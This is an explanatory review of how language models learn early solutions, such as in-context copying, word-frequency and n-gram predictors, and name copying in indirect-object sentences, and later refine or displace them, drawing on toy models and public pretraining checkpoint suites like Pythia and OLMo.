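# Early Solutions That Are Later Displaced: Evidence from Language Model Pretraining Checkpoints

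## Fast and slow solutions in small tasks, and the checkpoint records used to look for them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Developers pretrain the model by having it predict each token in a very large body of ordinary text from the tokens before it. After every batch of text, they adjust the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the correct tokens higher probabilities. Each such adjustment is one training step. Developers track progress with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and falls to 0.11 when it is 0.9.

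The loss measures only how good a network's predictions are, so it doesn't constrain how the network makes them, and many tasks can be solved in several ways. In small controlled tasks, researchers have observed networks learning one solution quickly and later replacing it with another that they learn more slowly. The first is called the fast solution and the second the slow solution. Displacement occurs when the network relies less on the fast solution as the slow one takes over its role. Outside researchers can study whether displacement also occurs when language models learn from ordinary text, because some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at successive points in training.

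Most current language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Their main components are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It scores how well the current token matches each earlier token, then brings in a mixture of their contents weighted by the scores. An MLP transforms the vector at one position without access to the others. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each possible token, and converts those into probabilities. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a particular behaviour.

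In-context learning means using information in the prompt to answer, with no change to the parameters. For example, if a prompt lists invented animals with invented names and then asks for one of the names, the model has to find it in the list. In-weights learning means storing associations in the parameters during training, which is how a model can name the capital of France. The best-studied toy case of displacement uses a task that a network can solve with either kind of learning.

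### In-context learning that appears and then fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built a task that either kind of learning can solve. They trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of handwritten characters drawn from 1,600 classes, with 20 images per class. Each sequence contained eight image–label pairs followed by a query image whose label the network had to supply. Three of the eight pairs came from the query's class, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels and ignore the context.

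Both routes give the right answer on the training sequences, so accuracy there cannot distinguish them. The team therefore wrote a separate test for each route. The first test randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to the two classes in each sequence, so a model can beat the 50% chance rate only by reading the context. In the second, no image in the context shares the query's class, so only memory helps.

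In runs of up to 50 million steps, in-context accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while accuracy on the memory test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had used the same setting in an earlier study but stopped at 500,000 steps, so they missed the decline. The team saw the same rise and fall at every network depth they tried, and also when they replaced the images with clusters of token vectors from the LLaMA language models. More classes made the decline gentler. A moderately skewed distribution, in which a few classes are common and most are rare, as words are in natural text, also made the decline gentler and delayed the peak. Each experiment used two seeds (a seed is the number that sets a run's random choices, such as its initial parameters). None of the experiments involved a language model, which the team names as perhaps their most significant limitation.

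Here the fast solution is the more general one, since it works on labels that were not in the training data, while the slow solution works only for the training classes. Singh and colleagues describe this as the opposite of grokking, the better-known case in which a network memorizes first and generalizes much later. A later solution can therefore be better or worse than the one it displaces.

### Why one solution slows the other

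In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reduce a task of this kind to a model small enough to analyze with algebra. They generate K items, each a random vector, and randomly label each one +1 or −1. A training sequence shows N of these item–label pairs (100 in most experiments) and then repeats one of the N items without its label. Again the network can copy the label from the context or remember it. The network is a single attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. It memorizes the labels and never learns to read the context when K is well below about 10,000, but it does read the context when K is well above that number. Near the threshold, some runs end up memorizing and others end up reading the context, with few in between.

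The natural explanation is capacity: with too many labels to store, the network falls back on the context. Nguyen and Reddy argue that speed decides instead, and their argument starts from a simplification. They treat the network's output as the sum of two logits, one from the MLP, which sees only the query item, and one from the attention head, which sees the context:

P(label is +1) = σ(z_MLP + z_ATT), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

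Two adjustable numbers describe the attention head. The first, β, sets how sharply the head concentrates on context items that match the query. The second, w, sets how strongly the label it finds there affects the output. Both start near zero, and in-context learning is in place once both are large. A real network need not separate these two roles so cleanly, so the two authors later tested the model's predictions on the full network.

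Early in training, gradient descent (the rule that moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss) gives approximately

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β.

c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and shrinks toward zero as the MLP memorizes. The other quantity, c₂, lies between 0 and 1 and also depends only on the MLP. Since c₁ multiplies both equations, memorization slows in-context learning. Every label that the MLP already predicts leaves less error for the attention head to reduce. Nguyen and Reddy describe the loss as "explained away". If the MLP memorizes everything first, the head never develops. The head does not affect the MLP at this stage, because its contribution is still too small.

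The equations also predict how long in-context learning takes to appear. Suppose that K is so large that the MLP makes no headway and c₁ stays at 1/2, and start from w = 0 and a small initial value β₀. While w is small, the c₂w term is negligible. Dividing the first equation by the second then gives dw/dβ = 1/w, and therefore w = √(2(β − β₀)). Putting this into the second equation and integrating from β₀ to infinity gives the acquisition time

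t ≈ N√(2π) e^(−β₀).

For N = 100 and β₀ = 0 this comes to about 251, in units that match training steps only up to a constant factor. Doubling the context length doubles the time. The time also depends exponentially on the starting value, so a run that begins at β₀ = −0.2 takes about one and a half times as long as one that begins at 0.2. Small random differences at the start should therefore produce a long tail of runs that learn late. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 100 seeds of the full network at each context length and found both the linear growth in the median time and the long tail. Because runs vary this much, a single one is a poor guide to when a solution normally appears.

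When K is finite, the two solutions compete on speed. In separate experiments with the MLP alone, the time it needed to memorize grew roughly as K^0.7. If speed decides the outcome, the threshold value of K should grow with context length as N^1.43, and the measured exponent in the full network was 1.41. The MLP had enough capacity to memorize every dataset in those experiments, from 500 pairs to 50,000, so limited capacity does not explain the threshold in this network. The two authors acknowledge that it may still matter in others.

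Once in-context learning is in place, the influence reverses. The loss is now approximately

c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where c₃ is the average of e raised to minus the MLP's logit for the correct label. It is about 1 before the MLP has memorized anything and falls as memorization proceeds. The factor e^(−w) slows the MLP drastically: at w = 5 it is below 0.01, so the attention head has left less than a hundredth of the original pressure to memorize. But memorization does not stop, and given enough steps c₃ becomes very small.

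The second term is regularization, a penalty on large parameter values that developers add to the loss, with λ as its strength. Without it, w would keep growing, ever more slowly, and in-context learning would persist because nothing would push it down. Regularization makes w settle where the reduction in loss from increasing w equals the added penalty, at c₃e^(−w) = λw. The solution is w = W(c₃/λ), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·e^x.

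With λ = 0.001 and c₃ still near 1, w is W(1000) ≈ 5.2, and the attention logit alone gives the right label a probability above 99%. When memorization has reduced c₃ to ten times λ, w is W(10) ≈ 1.75 and the probability is 85%. When c₃ is a tenth of λ, w is W(0.1) ≈ 0.09 and the probability is 52%, close to chance. In this model, memorization makes the fast solution redundant, and the penalty then removes it.

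The results of Singh and colleagues only partly fit the formula. In-context learning still faded when they penalized only the attention layers, and faded less when they penalized only the MLP layers, both of which agree with the formula. But it also faded with no regularization at all, which the formula rules out, and a moderate penalty on the whole network made it last. They infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller parameters than the memorizing one. Nguyen and Reddy concede that in a more complex network it is hard to disentangle how one global penalty affects several circuits. Their formula shows that redundancy plus a small penalty is enough to produce displacement. Other causes remain possible. The 2023 experiments suggest competition for space inside the network, since wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly.

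Two later papers complicate the idea of a simple race between fast and slow solutions. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the two solutions share second-layer circuits in a two-layer transformer and compete only over the first layer. As a result, the slow solution initially helps the fast one form. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) treat the switch between solutions as a trade-off between loss and complexity, in which a simpler solution dominates until the model has trained enough to justify a more complex one that fits the training tasks better.

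### Four signs of displacement, and why they may not carry over

These experiments suggest that a measure specific to the fast solution should rise and then fall across the checkpoints of a real language model. The measure has to be specific because in the handwriting task, accuracy on training sequences stayed at 100% through the whole change, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed it.

The overall loss should keep improving while the measure falls. If the loss gets worse, the fall is more likely due to an unstable run or a change in the data than to a better solution. This condition is easy to meet because the loss averages over every token in the text, so a narrow skill can vanish without visibly changing it.

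A second solution should grow as the first declines. The clearest evidence comes from inputs on which the two give different answers. In the 2025 experiments, Singh and colleagues took two classes from training and swapped their labels in the context. A network that uses the labels in the context scores 100% on such sequences, and one that relies on the labels it learned in training scores zero, so a single accuracy curve shows which solution dominates at each checkpoint. The later solution can also be a hybrid of memory and context. In these experiments, it used memory to choose among the labels in the context, but it needed the correct label to be there. Accuracy on the test of pure memory hardly rose above chance.

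Finally, causal interventions, which replace or remove an internal activation or parameter to measure how the output changes, should link both solutions to the network's behaviour. Singh and colleagues replaced the second-layer weights in early checkpoints with those from the end of training, and in-context learning still rose and fell as it had originally. When they instead froze the first-layer weights at a chosen moment, behaviour stopped changing from then on. The switch therefore happened in the first layer, which attention patterns alone could only have suggested.

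It is uncertain whether real pretraining should show any of this, partly because a model sees most of its pretraining text only about once. Near their threshold, by contrast, Nguyen and Reddy trained on 9,666 pairs for up to about 450,000 steps with 128 sequences in a batch, so each pair was the query up to about 6,000 times. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained their standard models on 300 billion tokens from a collection of 334 billion, so the models never saw some of it. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) describes the main training stage of OLMo 2 7B, a newer model from the Allen Institute for AI, as one pass through about 4 trillion tokens. With so little repetition, c₃ in the formula would stay well above λ, and the fast solution would not be expected to fade.

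That argument applies to whole passages but not to the common names, phrases and facts within them. These recur thousands of times in a single pass, so a network has ample opportunity to store them in its weights. Displacement in a language model might therefore be complete for frequent material and absent for rare material. Results from the handwriting task also suggest this, since networks whose training on skewed distributions stopped early combined in-context and in-weights learning.

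The other reason is that a language model has many more circuits. A toy network has two routes to one answer, while a language model has many heads and MLPs that contribute to thousands of tasks at once, and the same head may serve several of them. Training pressure from an unrelated task could preserve a fast solution long after it stops being useful for its original task, or destroy it early. Nguyen and Reddy warn that larger models may contain many sub-circuits, and that natural tasks often lack a clear line between memorization and generalization.

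### The public checkpoint suites

Looking for the four signs requires a checkpoint suite, a public family of models with many checkpoints and, ideally, the training data in its original order. Researchers have used Pythia most. Biderman and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a curated collection of mostly English text. They then trained the same eight sizes on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates, which has only 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times. All models on the same version of the data were trained on the same text in the same order, and the team released tools that reconstruct the exact content of every batch. Researchers can therefore check what text a model was trained on just before its behaviour changed.

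Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. A model has therefore trained on about 1.1 billion tokens by step 512, about 2.1 billion by step 1,000, about 21 billion by step 10,000 and about 300 billion by the last step.

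This spacing is close enough to follow slow changes but coarser than it looks for fast ones. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, found that the matrix that turns Pythia's final vectors into logits reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600. The suite has only two checkpoints in that interval, which can show that something changed but give little evidence of which of two changes came first.

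Some of the released files are also wrong. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) reports that, for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the eleven checkpoints labelled step 54,000 to step 64,000 contain the final weights. A skill that improves steadily would therefore appear to jump to its final level at step 54,000 and drop back at step 65,000, and a search for displacement would pick up this artificial rise and fall. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) identified another faulty file, at step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter model. Comparing the files of neighbouring checkpoints before plotting results takes little effort and can catch such errors.

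Pythia has only one run per model size and dataset, which is a weakness because acquisition times in the toy model have a long tail. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The 45 new runs have about 7,000 checkpoints, saved on the same schedule of steps, and the release includes the shuffled data for each seed. With the original runs there are ten per size, enough to tell a regular feature of training from an accident of one run, though only in small models. A new seed changes the initial parameters and the data order together. It also changes the sequences themselves, because the training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

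Separating the effects of data order and initialization requires extra models. PolyPythias includes 160-million-parameter variants meant to differ only in data order, and others meant to differ only in initial parameters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the second group does not use different initializations, and retrained two such models themselves.

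The OLMo families come from the Allen Institute for AI and reach much further into training. OLMo 2 has models of 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *How2Everything* (2026) lists the last pretraining step as 928,646 for the 7B model and 1,907,359 for the 1B model. Olmo 3, from late 2025, has 7B and 32B models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) matches their checkpoint names to token counts, at about 4.2 million tokens per step for the 7B model and 8.4 million for the 32B. Step numbers from different suites therefore need to be converted to tokens before they can be compared.

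| Suite | Runs | Tokens per step | First checkpoint after training begins | End of main stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M–12B | 1 per size and dataset | 2.1 million | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | step 143,000 (300 billion tokens) |
| PolyPythias, 14M–410M | 10 per size, with the originals | 2.1 million | step 1 (2.1 million tokens) | step 143,000 (300 billion tokens) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | about 4 million | about 1 billion tokens | step 928,646 (about 4 trillion tokens) |
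| Olmo 3 7B | 1 | about 4.2 million | step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens) | step 1,413,814 (5.9 trillion tokens) |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1 | about 8.4 million | step 1,000 (8.4 billion tokens) | step 656,000 (5.5 trillion tokens) |

The newer families are also trained in stages. The main stage is followed by midtraining, a form of annealing in which the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls and the data mixture changes for a short period. Olmo 3 then adds a stage on long documents. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) draws checkpoints from all three stages. Scores can change abruptly between stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the 7B model's mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, which took it from 5.9 to 6 trillion tokens, and then fell to 54.4 after the long-document stage. New data could explain either change without one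 solution displacing another, so the main stage is a safer place to look for displacement.

No suite first released in 2026 has replaced these. Studies from October and November 2026 still use Pythia, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3; He and colleagues, for instance, use three sizes of Pythia and the 7B model of OLMo 2. Which suite is suitable depends on when the change being studied happens. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses checkpoints from OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia and two 7B LLM360 models with very different training data. Its checkpoints are roughly 20 billion tokens apart, which suits skills that develop over hundreds of billions of tokens but would miss the early period. van der Wal and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that the attention heads that support in-context copying form at about 2.5 billion tokens. Pythia has checkpoints before and after that point, but Olmo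 3 has none between initialization and step 1,000, by which time its 7B model has been trained on 4.2 billion tokens.

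## Word frequency and short word sequences as early predictors

The simplest way to predict the next token is to ignore the preceding text and favour common tokens. A slightly better way is to look only at the last token or the last few. Researchers describe such predictors with n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens or words. An n-gram probability is the chance of a token given the n − 1 tokens before it, estimated by counting. In "She moved to San Francisco", the unigram probability (n = 1) of "Francisco" is its share of all tokens in a corpus. Its bigram probability (n = 2) is the share of occurrences of "San" that are followed by "Francisco", and its trigram probability (n = 3) is the same share for "to San".

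To find out whether a language model predicts in one of these ways, researchers compare its probabilities with those from the n-gram counts. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(w) log₂[q(w)/p(w)].

Here q is the n-gram distribution, p is the model's distribution, and the sum runs over every token w. The divergence is the average extra loss, in bits, from predicting with p when the tokens follow q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If q gives two tokens 50% each and p gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits.

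### Approaching the n-gram distributions and leaving them

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two transformers (GPT-2 and BERT) and two LSTMs on books and Wikipedia articles. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time. Early in training, all four models' predictions moved closer to the unigram distribution, which reflects only how often each word occurs, and then moved away from it. The predictions spent longer moving closer to the bigram distribution, which gives the probability of each word based on the one before it, and then moved away from that too.

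Any improving model will move somewhat closer to the unigram distribution, because common tokens are often the right answer. But this can't explain why the models later moved away from it, or what happened to rare words such as "lollipop". A frequency-based predictor gives "lollipop" a lower probability than a random guess over the whole vocabulary would. The LSTM's predictions still shifted towards that lower value, and for a while they were worse than chance on that word.

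Unigram and bigram distributions resemble each other, so a model that approaches the unigram distribution also gets closer to the bigram one. Chang and Bergen attribute most of the initial fall in bigram divergence to this resemblance. As evidence for a separate bigram phase, they report that the models kept approaching the bigram distribution after they had started moving away from the unigram one.

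Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found the same rise and fall in Pythia. The 410-million-parameter model was closest to the unigram distribution at step 256 (about 540 million tokens), and the 1-billion-parameter model at step 128 (about 270 million tokens). Their checkpoints roughly double in step number each time, so the two models differ by only one checkpoint.

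### A test on synthetic text

Natural text is poorly suited to testing for n-gram prediction because no n-gram rule is the best predictor of it. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) instead generated text for which such a rule is the best possible predictor. They counted single tokens and token pairs in Pythia's training data, then drew each token independently according to its frequency for the unigram text and according to the preceding token for the bigram text. They measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on sequences of 2,049 tokens.

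Word order carries no information in unigram text, so a model that has learned to expect "Francisco" after "San" will do worse on it than a model that knows only word frequencies. In this test, as with the swapped labels in the handwriting experiments, the early and late solutions make different predictions.

On both kinds of text, Pythia's loss fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The loss on unigram text reached its low point first. On text built from trigrams, the loss plateaued at about the same time instead of rising. Extra seeds barely changed the curves. The team also retrained two small models with a much longer warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate increases, and this did not consistently change the shape of the curves.

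Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in loss to in-context learning, though they call the evidence correlational. A model can detect from the prompt that the text is random and adjust its predictions. If so, its loss should be lower at later positions in a sequence, where it has more evidence. They checked this at six checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000, loss had begun to fall at later positions in unigram sequences, and this drop became clearer after step 8,000. On bigram text, the effect appeared only after step 8,000, well after the second fall had begun. In-context learning therefore explains the second fall on unigram text better than it explains the start of the second fall on bigram text.

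In the smaller models, the loss seemed to rise again late in training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that all models learn simple statistics first and that more sophisticated features later eclipse them, with larger models better able to retain both. If so, limited capacity would be the cause of the displacement.

### Learning curves for single tokens

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five 124-million-parameter models, each with its own seed and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. To see changes that do not show up in the average loss, they followed one million individual tokens, each in a fixed context that was not in the training data.

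The early phases are visible in the text these models generate. At step 100, 99.8% of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of completions contained the phrase "of the first". The models' predictions were most similar to unigram predictions around step 1,000, then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram predictions in that order. Step 1,000 is only 33 million tokens in these runs, far fewer than in Pythia, so the unigram phase does not occur after a fixed amount of text.

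The team measured each token's forgettability by summing all the increases in loss along its smoothed learning curve. Tokens that were probable given the previous four were less forgettable. Token frequency explained 8% of the variance in forgettability, and this 5-gram probability explained a further 15%. Frequency explained 76% of the variance in when the models learned a token. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) also reports that models learn frequent tokens earlier.

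Forgetting could be lasting or temporary. Of 269 tokens that scored high on forgettability but ended with a low loss, 92% had a sudden rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. Another 122 tokens, which had very low 5-gram probabilities, seemed to be learned very early. Most reached their lowest loss within 1,000 steps, and their loss then rose substantially. Almost none were ever predicted more than 5% better than chance, so the apparent early learning was mostly a side effect of the unigram phase.

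These changes were also very consistent across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. Each run received the data in a different order, so the shared rises and falls must come from something about the state of the models at that stage of training, not from the particular examples in a batch. But Chang and colleagues point out that a higher loss on one token does not always mean a worse model. When several continuations are plausible, a model that spreads its probability more accurately may give less to the one that happened to occur.

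### Three heuristics across 1,418 model instances

The broadest study is *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025). It covers 1,418 model instances, counting each size, seed and checkpoint separately. These include Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with the PolyPythias seeds, and GPT-2 models trained on OpenWebText, a web corpus.

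The team also trained 18 small models, six for each of three architectures: Pythia's transformer, Mamba (a state-space model), and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). Models with the same seed received the same sequences at the same steps, so differences between them could not come from the data.

The researchers tested the models on words in natural sentences that did not occur in any of the models' training data. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with the word's 1- to 5-gram log-probabilities in the model's training corpus. They also measured semantic similarity, meaning how close a standard vector for the word is to the average vector of the words before it.

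In every type of model, the correlation between the model's predictions and unigram probability peaked first, then the correlations with longer n-grams peaked in order of length. As correlations with longer n-grams rose, correlations with shorter ones fell, and this fall was greater in larger models. From step 80 on, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or more with each other, even across architectures. The phases therefore do not depend on attention. The team suggests that next-word prediction itself may be the main cause, although its Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

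A second experiment tested whether word frequency still matters once 5-gram probability is accounted for. The two are correlated, so a model could appear to use frequency only because it uses 5-grams. At each checkpoint, a linear regression predicted the model's log-probability from three heuristics: unigram probability, 5-gram probability and semantic similarity. With all variables on the same scale, the sizes of the coefficients are comparable.

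The coefficients changed in three phases. In the first, the unigram and similarity coefficients rose sharply from about zero, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. In the second, the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. In the third, all the coefficients levelled off. The unigram coefficient never returned to zero, so the models continued to give frequent words more probability than their 5-gram probabilities justified. This excess was larger in small models.

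At the height of the unigram phase, the three heuristics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. This share then fell, most in the largest Pythia models, but stayed above 50%. The largest models also began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks during this last phase, so they were probably using information that the three heuristics leave out.

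*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that models can also use frequency as a heuristic for questions about the world, in this case when comparing two entities.

### Refinement or displacement

These results show two of the signs of displacement. The match with a simple predictor rises and then falls, and the match with a better predictor grows meanwhile. Michaelov and colleagues note that the opposite movements of the unigram and 5-gram coefficients suggest "some degree of competition or incompatibility". But the two predictors are related in a way that the two solutions in the handwriting task were not. A longer n-gram contains the shorter one. Averaging the bigram probabilities of a word over all possible previous words gives back its unigram probability:

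P(w) = Σ P(v) P(w | v), summed over every previous word v.

A bigram log-probability can also be written as a unigram log-probability plus a correction:

log P(w | v) = log P(w) + log[P(v, w) / (P(v) P(w))].

Suppose that "Francisco" makes up one in 100,000 tokens and follows 40% of the occurrences of "San". Its log-probability after "San" is then −1.3 bits, the sum of a frequency term of −16.6 bits and a correction of +15.3 bits. If a network first learned the frequency term and later added the correction, its predictions would move far from the unigram distribution, but this would be refinement, because the later predictor keeps the earlier one and builds on it. The network could instead learn the bigram log-probability directly, in separate parameters. The frequency term would then be redundant and could be displaced, fading as in-context learning did in Nguyen and Reddy's model.

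The model's output could be the same under refinement and displacement, so correlations, KL divergences and the regression can't distinguish them. If a model's predictions matched 5-gram probabilities exactly, the unigram coefficient would be zero even if the network computed those probabilities by correcting word frequencies. The remaining positive coefficient is also ambiguous, because many 5-grams are too rare for reliable counts and a good predictor should therefore give some weight to simpler statistics in either case. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which occurred.

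The evidence on word frequency favours refinement. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a single direction that encodes the unigram distribution in the matrix that turns a model's final vector into logits. A final vector pointing along this direction produces roughly the corpus frequencies. In Pythia, the direction is absent before training and forms within a few thousand steps. It is also present in the finished Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

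The team then split each final vector into a part along this direction and a remainder that depends on the context. This makes the prediction a product of two factors:

P(w | context) ∝ P(w)^λ × L(w),

where L(w) is the contribution of the context and λ measures how strongly the model applies word frequency. If one word is 1,000 times as common as another, frequency favours it by a factor of 1,000 at λ = 1, by about 32 at λ = 0.5, and not at all at λ = 0.

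In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. When the researchers switched to an unrelated article partway through, λ jumped back up. When they shuffled the tokens of a passage, λ stayed high throughout. Directly lowering λ improved one small Llama model's score on a mathematics benchmark, and raising it made the score worse. Finished models therefore still have a frequency predictor and use it less when the context is informative.

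This may also explain why Pythia's loss on random text eventually recovers. A model that has kept its frequency predictor only needs to detect that the context is useless and rely on frequency again. The late rise in loss in small models could then come from weaker detection rather than a missing frequency predictor. This would agree better with the regressions of Michaelov and colleagues, in which small models relied on frequency more than large ones did. But the explanation is untested, because nobody has measured λ on the synthetic text across checkpoints.

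Wang and colleagues provide weaker evidence of the same kind. They trained simple predictors, called linear probes, to recover each token's log-frequency from a model's internal vectors. The probes remained accurate long after the models' output had diverged from the unigram distribution. The team warns, however, that a model may not use the information a probe can recover.

A small experiment shows how refinement could proceed for longer sequences. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025), a simplified two-layer transformer learned to predict artificial trigram text with a vocabulary of five tokens. Its loss plateaued for long periods between quick drops. The trigram predictor emerged at the last drop, when the second of the two first-layer attention heads began to attend to the token two places back, giving the network one more token to use.

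### Bigram subnetworks in trained models

*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for bigrams. Chang and Bergen searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of parameters that produces bigram predictions when every other parameter is zero. Their method freezes the model's parameters and assigns each one a mask value between 0 and 1. It then trains the mask values, which gradually move to 0 or 1, so that the masked model matches bigram probabilities while keeping as few parameters as possible. The search does not mask the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

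In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the remaining parameters was enough to approximate bigram predictions. Its losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a true bigram model, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Most of the subnetwork's parameters were in MLPs, with the largest share in the first layer.

Chang and Bergen repeated the search at 16 checkpoints. The subnetwork kept improving for more than 2,000 steps after the full model began to move away from bigram predictions, peaked at around step 4,000, and then declined slowly. If a better solution were displacing the bigram predictor, the subnetwork should have started to get worse when the full model moved away. With 500,000 parameters, the best correlation was 0.949 at step 4,000 and 0.919 at the end of training. They suggest that later training partly reuses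 these parameters for more nuanced predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to isolate.

However, a search this flexible can construct a bigram predictor that the model never used. With no limit on the number of parameters, the researchers reached a correlation of 0.90 in a Pythia model with random parameters. When they gave that model the trained token embeddings, the correlation rose to 0.986, almost the same as the trained model's 0.987. Much of the bigram information therefore seems to come from the embeddings, and finding a subnetwork is weak evidence of how training changed the layers between input and output.

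Causal interventions are stronger evidence that these parameters matter. When the researchers removed the small bigram subnetwork from the trained model, its loss rose dramatically. Removing a random set of the same size, with the same distribution across layers, had almost no effect. Removing a somewhat larger set, selected to preserve the full model's predictions, did similar damage to removing the bigram subnetwork. Without the bigram subnetwork, the model repeated a single frequent token. This is consistent with word frequency being encoded in the output embeddings and the first layers adding corrections to it.

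The removal experiment does not prove that the trained model makes bigram predictions internally, and the two researchers do not claim that it does. The first layer converts representations of the current token into ones suited to predicting the next, and almost every later computation depends on that conversion, so removing it would damage the model whether or not it also served as a bigram predictor. Each checkpoint also has its own mask, so the subnetwork at the end of training may not consist of the parameters that produced bigram predictions early on.

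Some displacement could therefore happen within the overall refinement, with individual parameters changing roles while the bigram information remains. The slow decline after step 4,000 would fit this. The features in Pythia's output weights that He and colleagues saw peak early and decay might also fit, although that result depends heavily on the checkpoints nearest initialization.

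## Copying the repeated name before learning to suppress it

An early n-gram predictor is less accurate than the one that replaces it, but still better than guessing on most text. On some tasks the early solution is worse than guessing, so a model's accuracy drops below chance before it rises. The best-studied case is indirect object identification, in which a model must finish a sentence such as "Mary and John were at the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 Small does this in terms of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads move names towards the output, and others suppress the name that occurs twice.

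That work describes a finished model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the same task through Pythia's training and found a period in which the models favour "John".

### The below-chance window

Dahiya and Blondin measure the model's preference with the logit difference at the last token of the prompt:

LD = ℓ(Mary) − ℓ(John).

The logit difference (LD) is the logit of the name that occurs once minus the logit of the name that occurs twice. Both logits come from the same position, so when "Mary" occurs once and "John" twice, LD equals the natural logarithm of P(Mary)/P(John). At an LD of −0.75, "John" is about twice as probable as "Mary". At +3.79, "Mary" is about 44 times as probable as "John". Accuracy is the share of prompts with a positive LD, and guessing gives 50%. Every sentence template occurs with the names in both orders, so a name's position does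 not indicate whether it is the correct answer.

Pythia 160M's accuracy started near 50%, fell to a low of 31.7% at step 2,000 (about 4.2 billion tokens) and later rose to near ceiling. The 410M model's accuracy was lowest at the same step, at 29.3%, and the 1B model's was lowest at step 1,000, at 36.3%. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on a fixed sample of the Pile kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

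The error is in the relative probabilities of the two names. At the 160M floor, the model gave "John" a probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2% on average, and its top prediction was neither name on 98.7% of prompts. Someone reading its output would not have noticed a problem with names in particular.

Dahiya and Blondin found the dip in all nine PolyPythias runs they examined at 160M, which vary the seed, the data order or the initial parameters. Accuracy fell below chance in every run, and the lowest accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%, with a mean of 27.7%. The dip also appeared when the wording changed. The original 160M model's accuracy fell to 34.2% with new names and templates, and to 2.9% on 34 hand-written sentences with more varied syntax. When each name was two tokens long and the score covered the whole name, accuracy was 7.5% at step 2,000 and 93.3% at the end of training.

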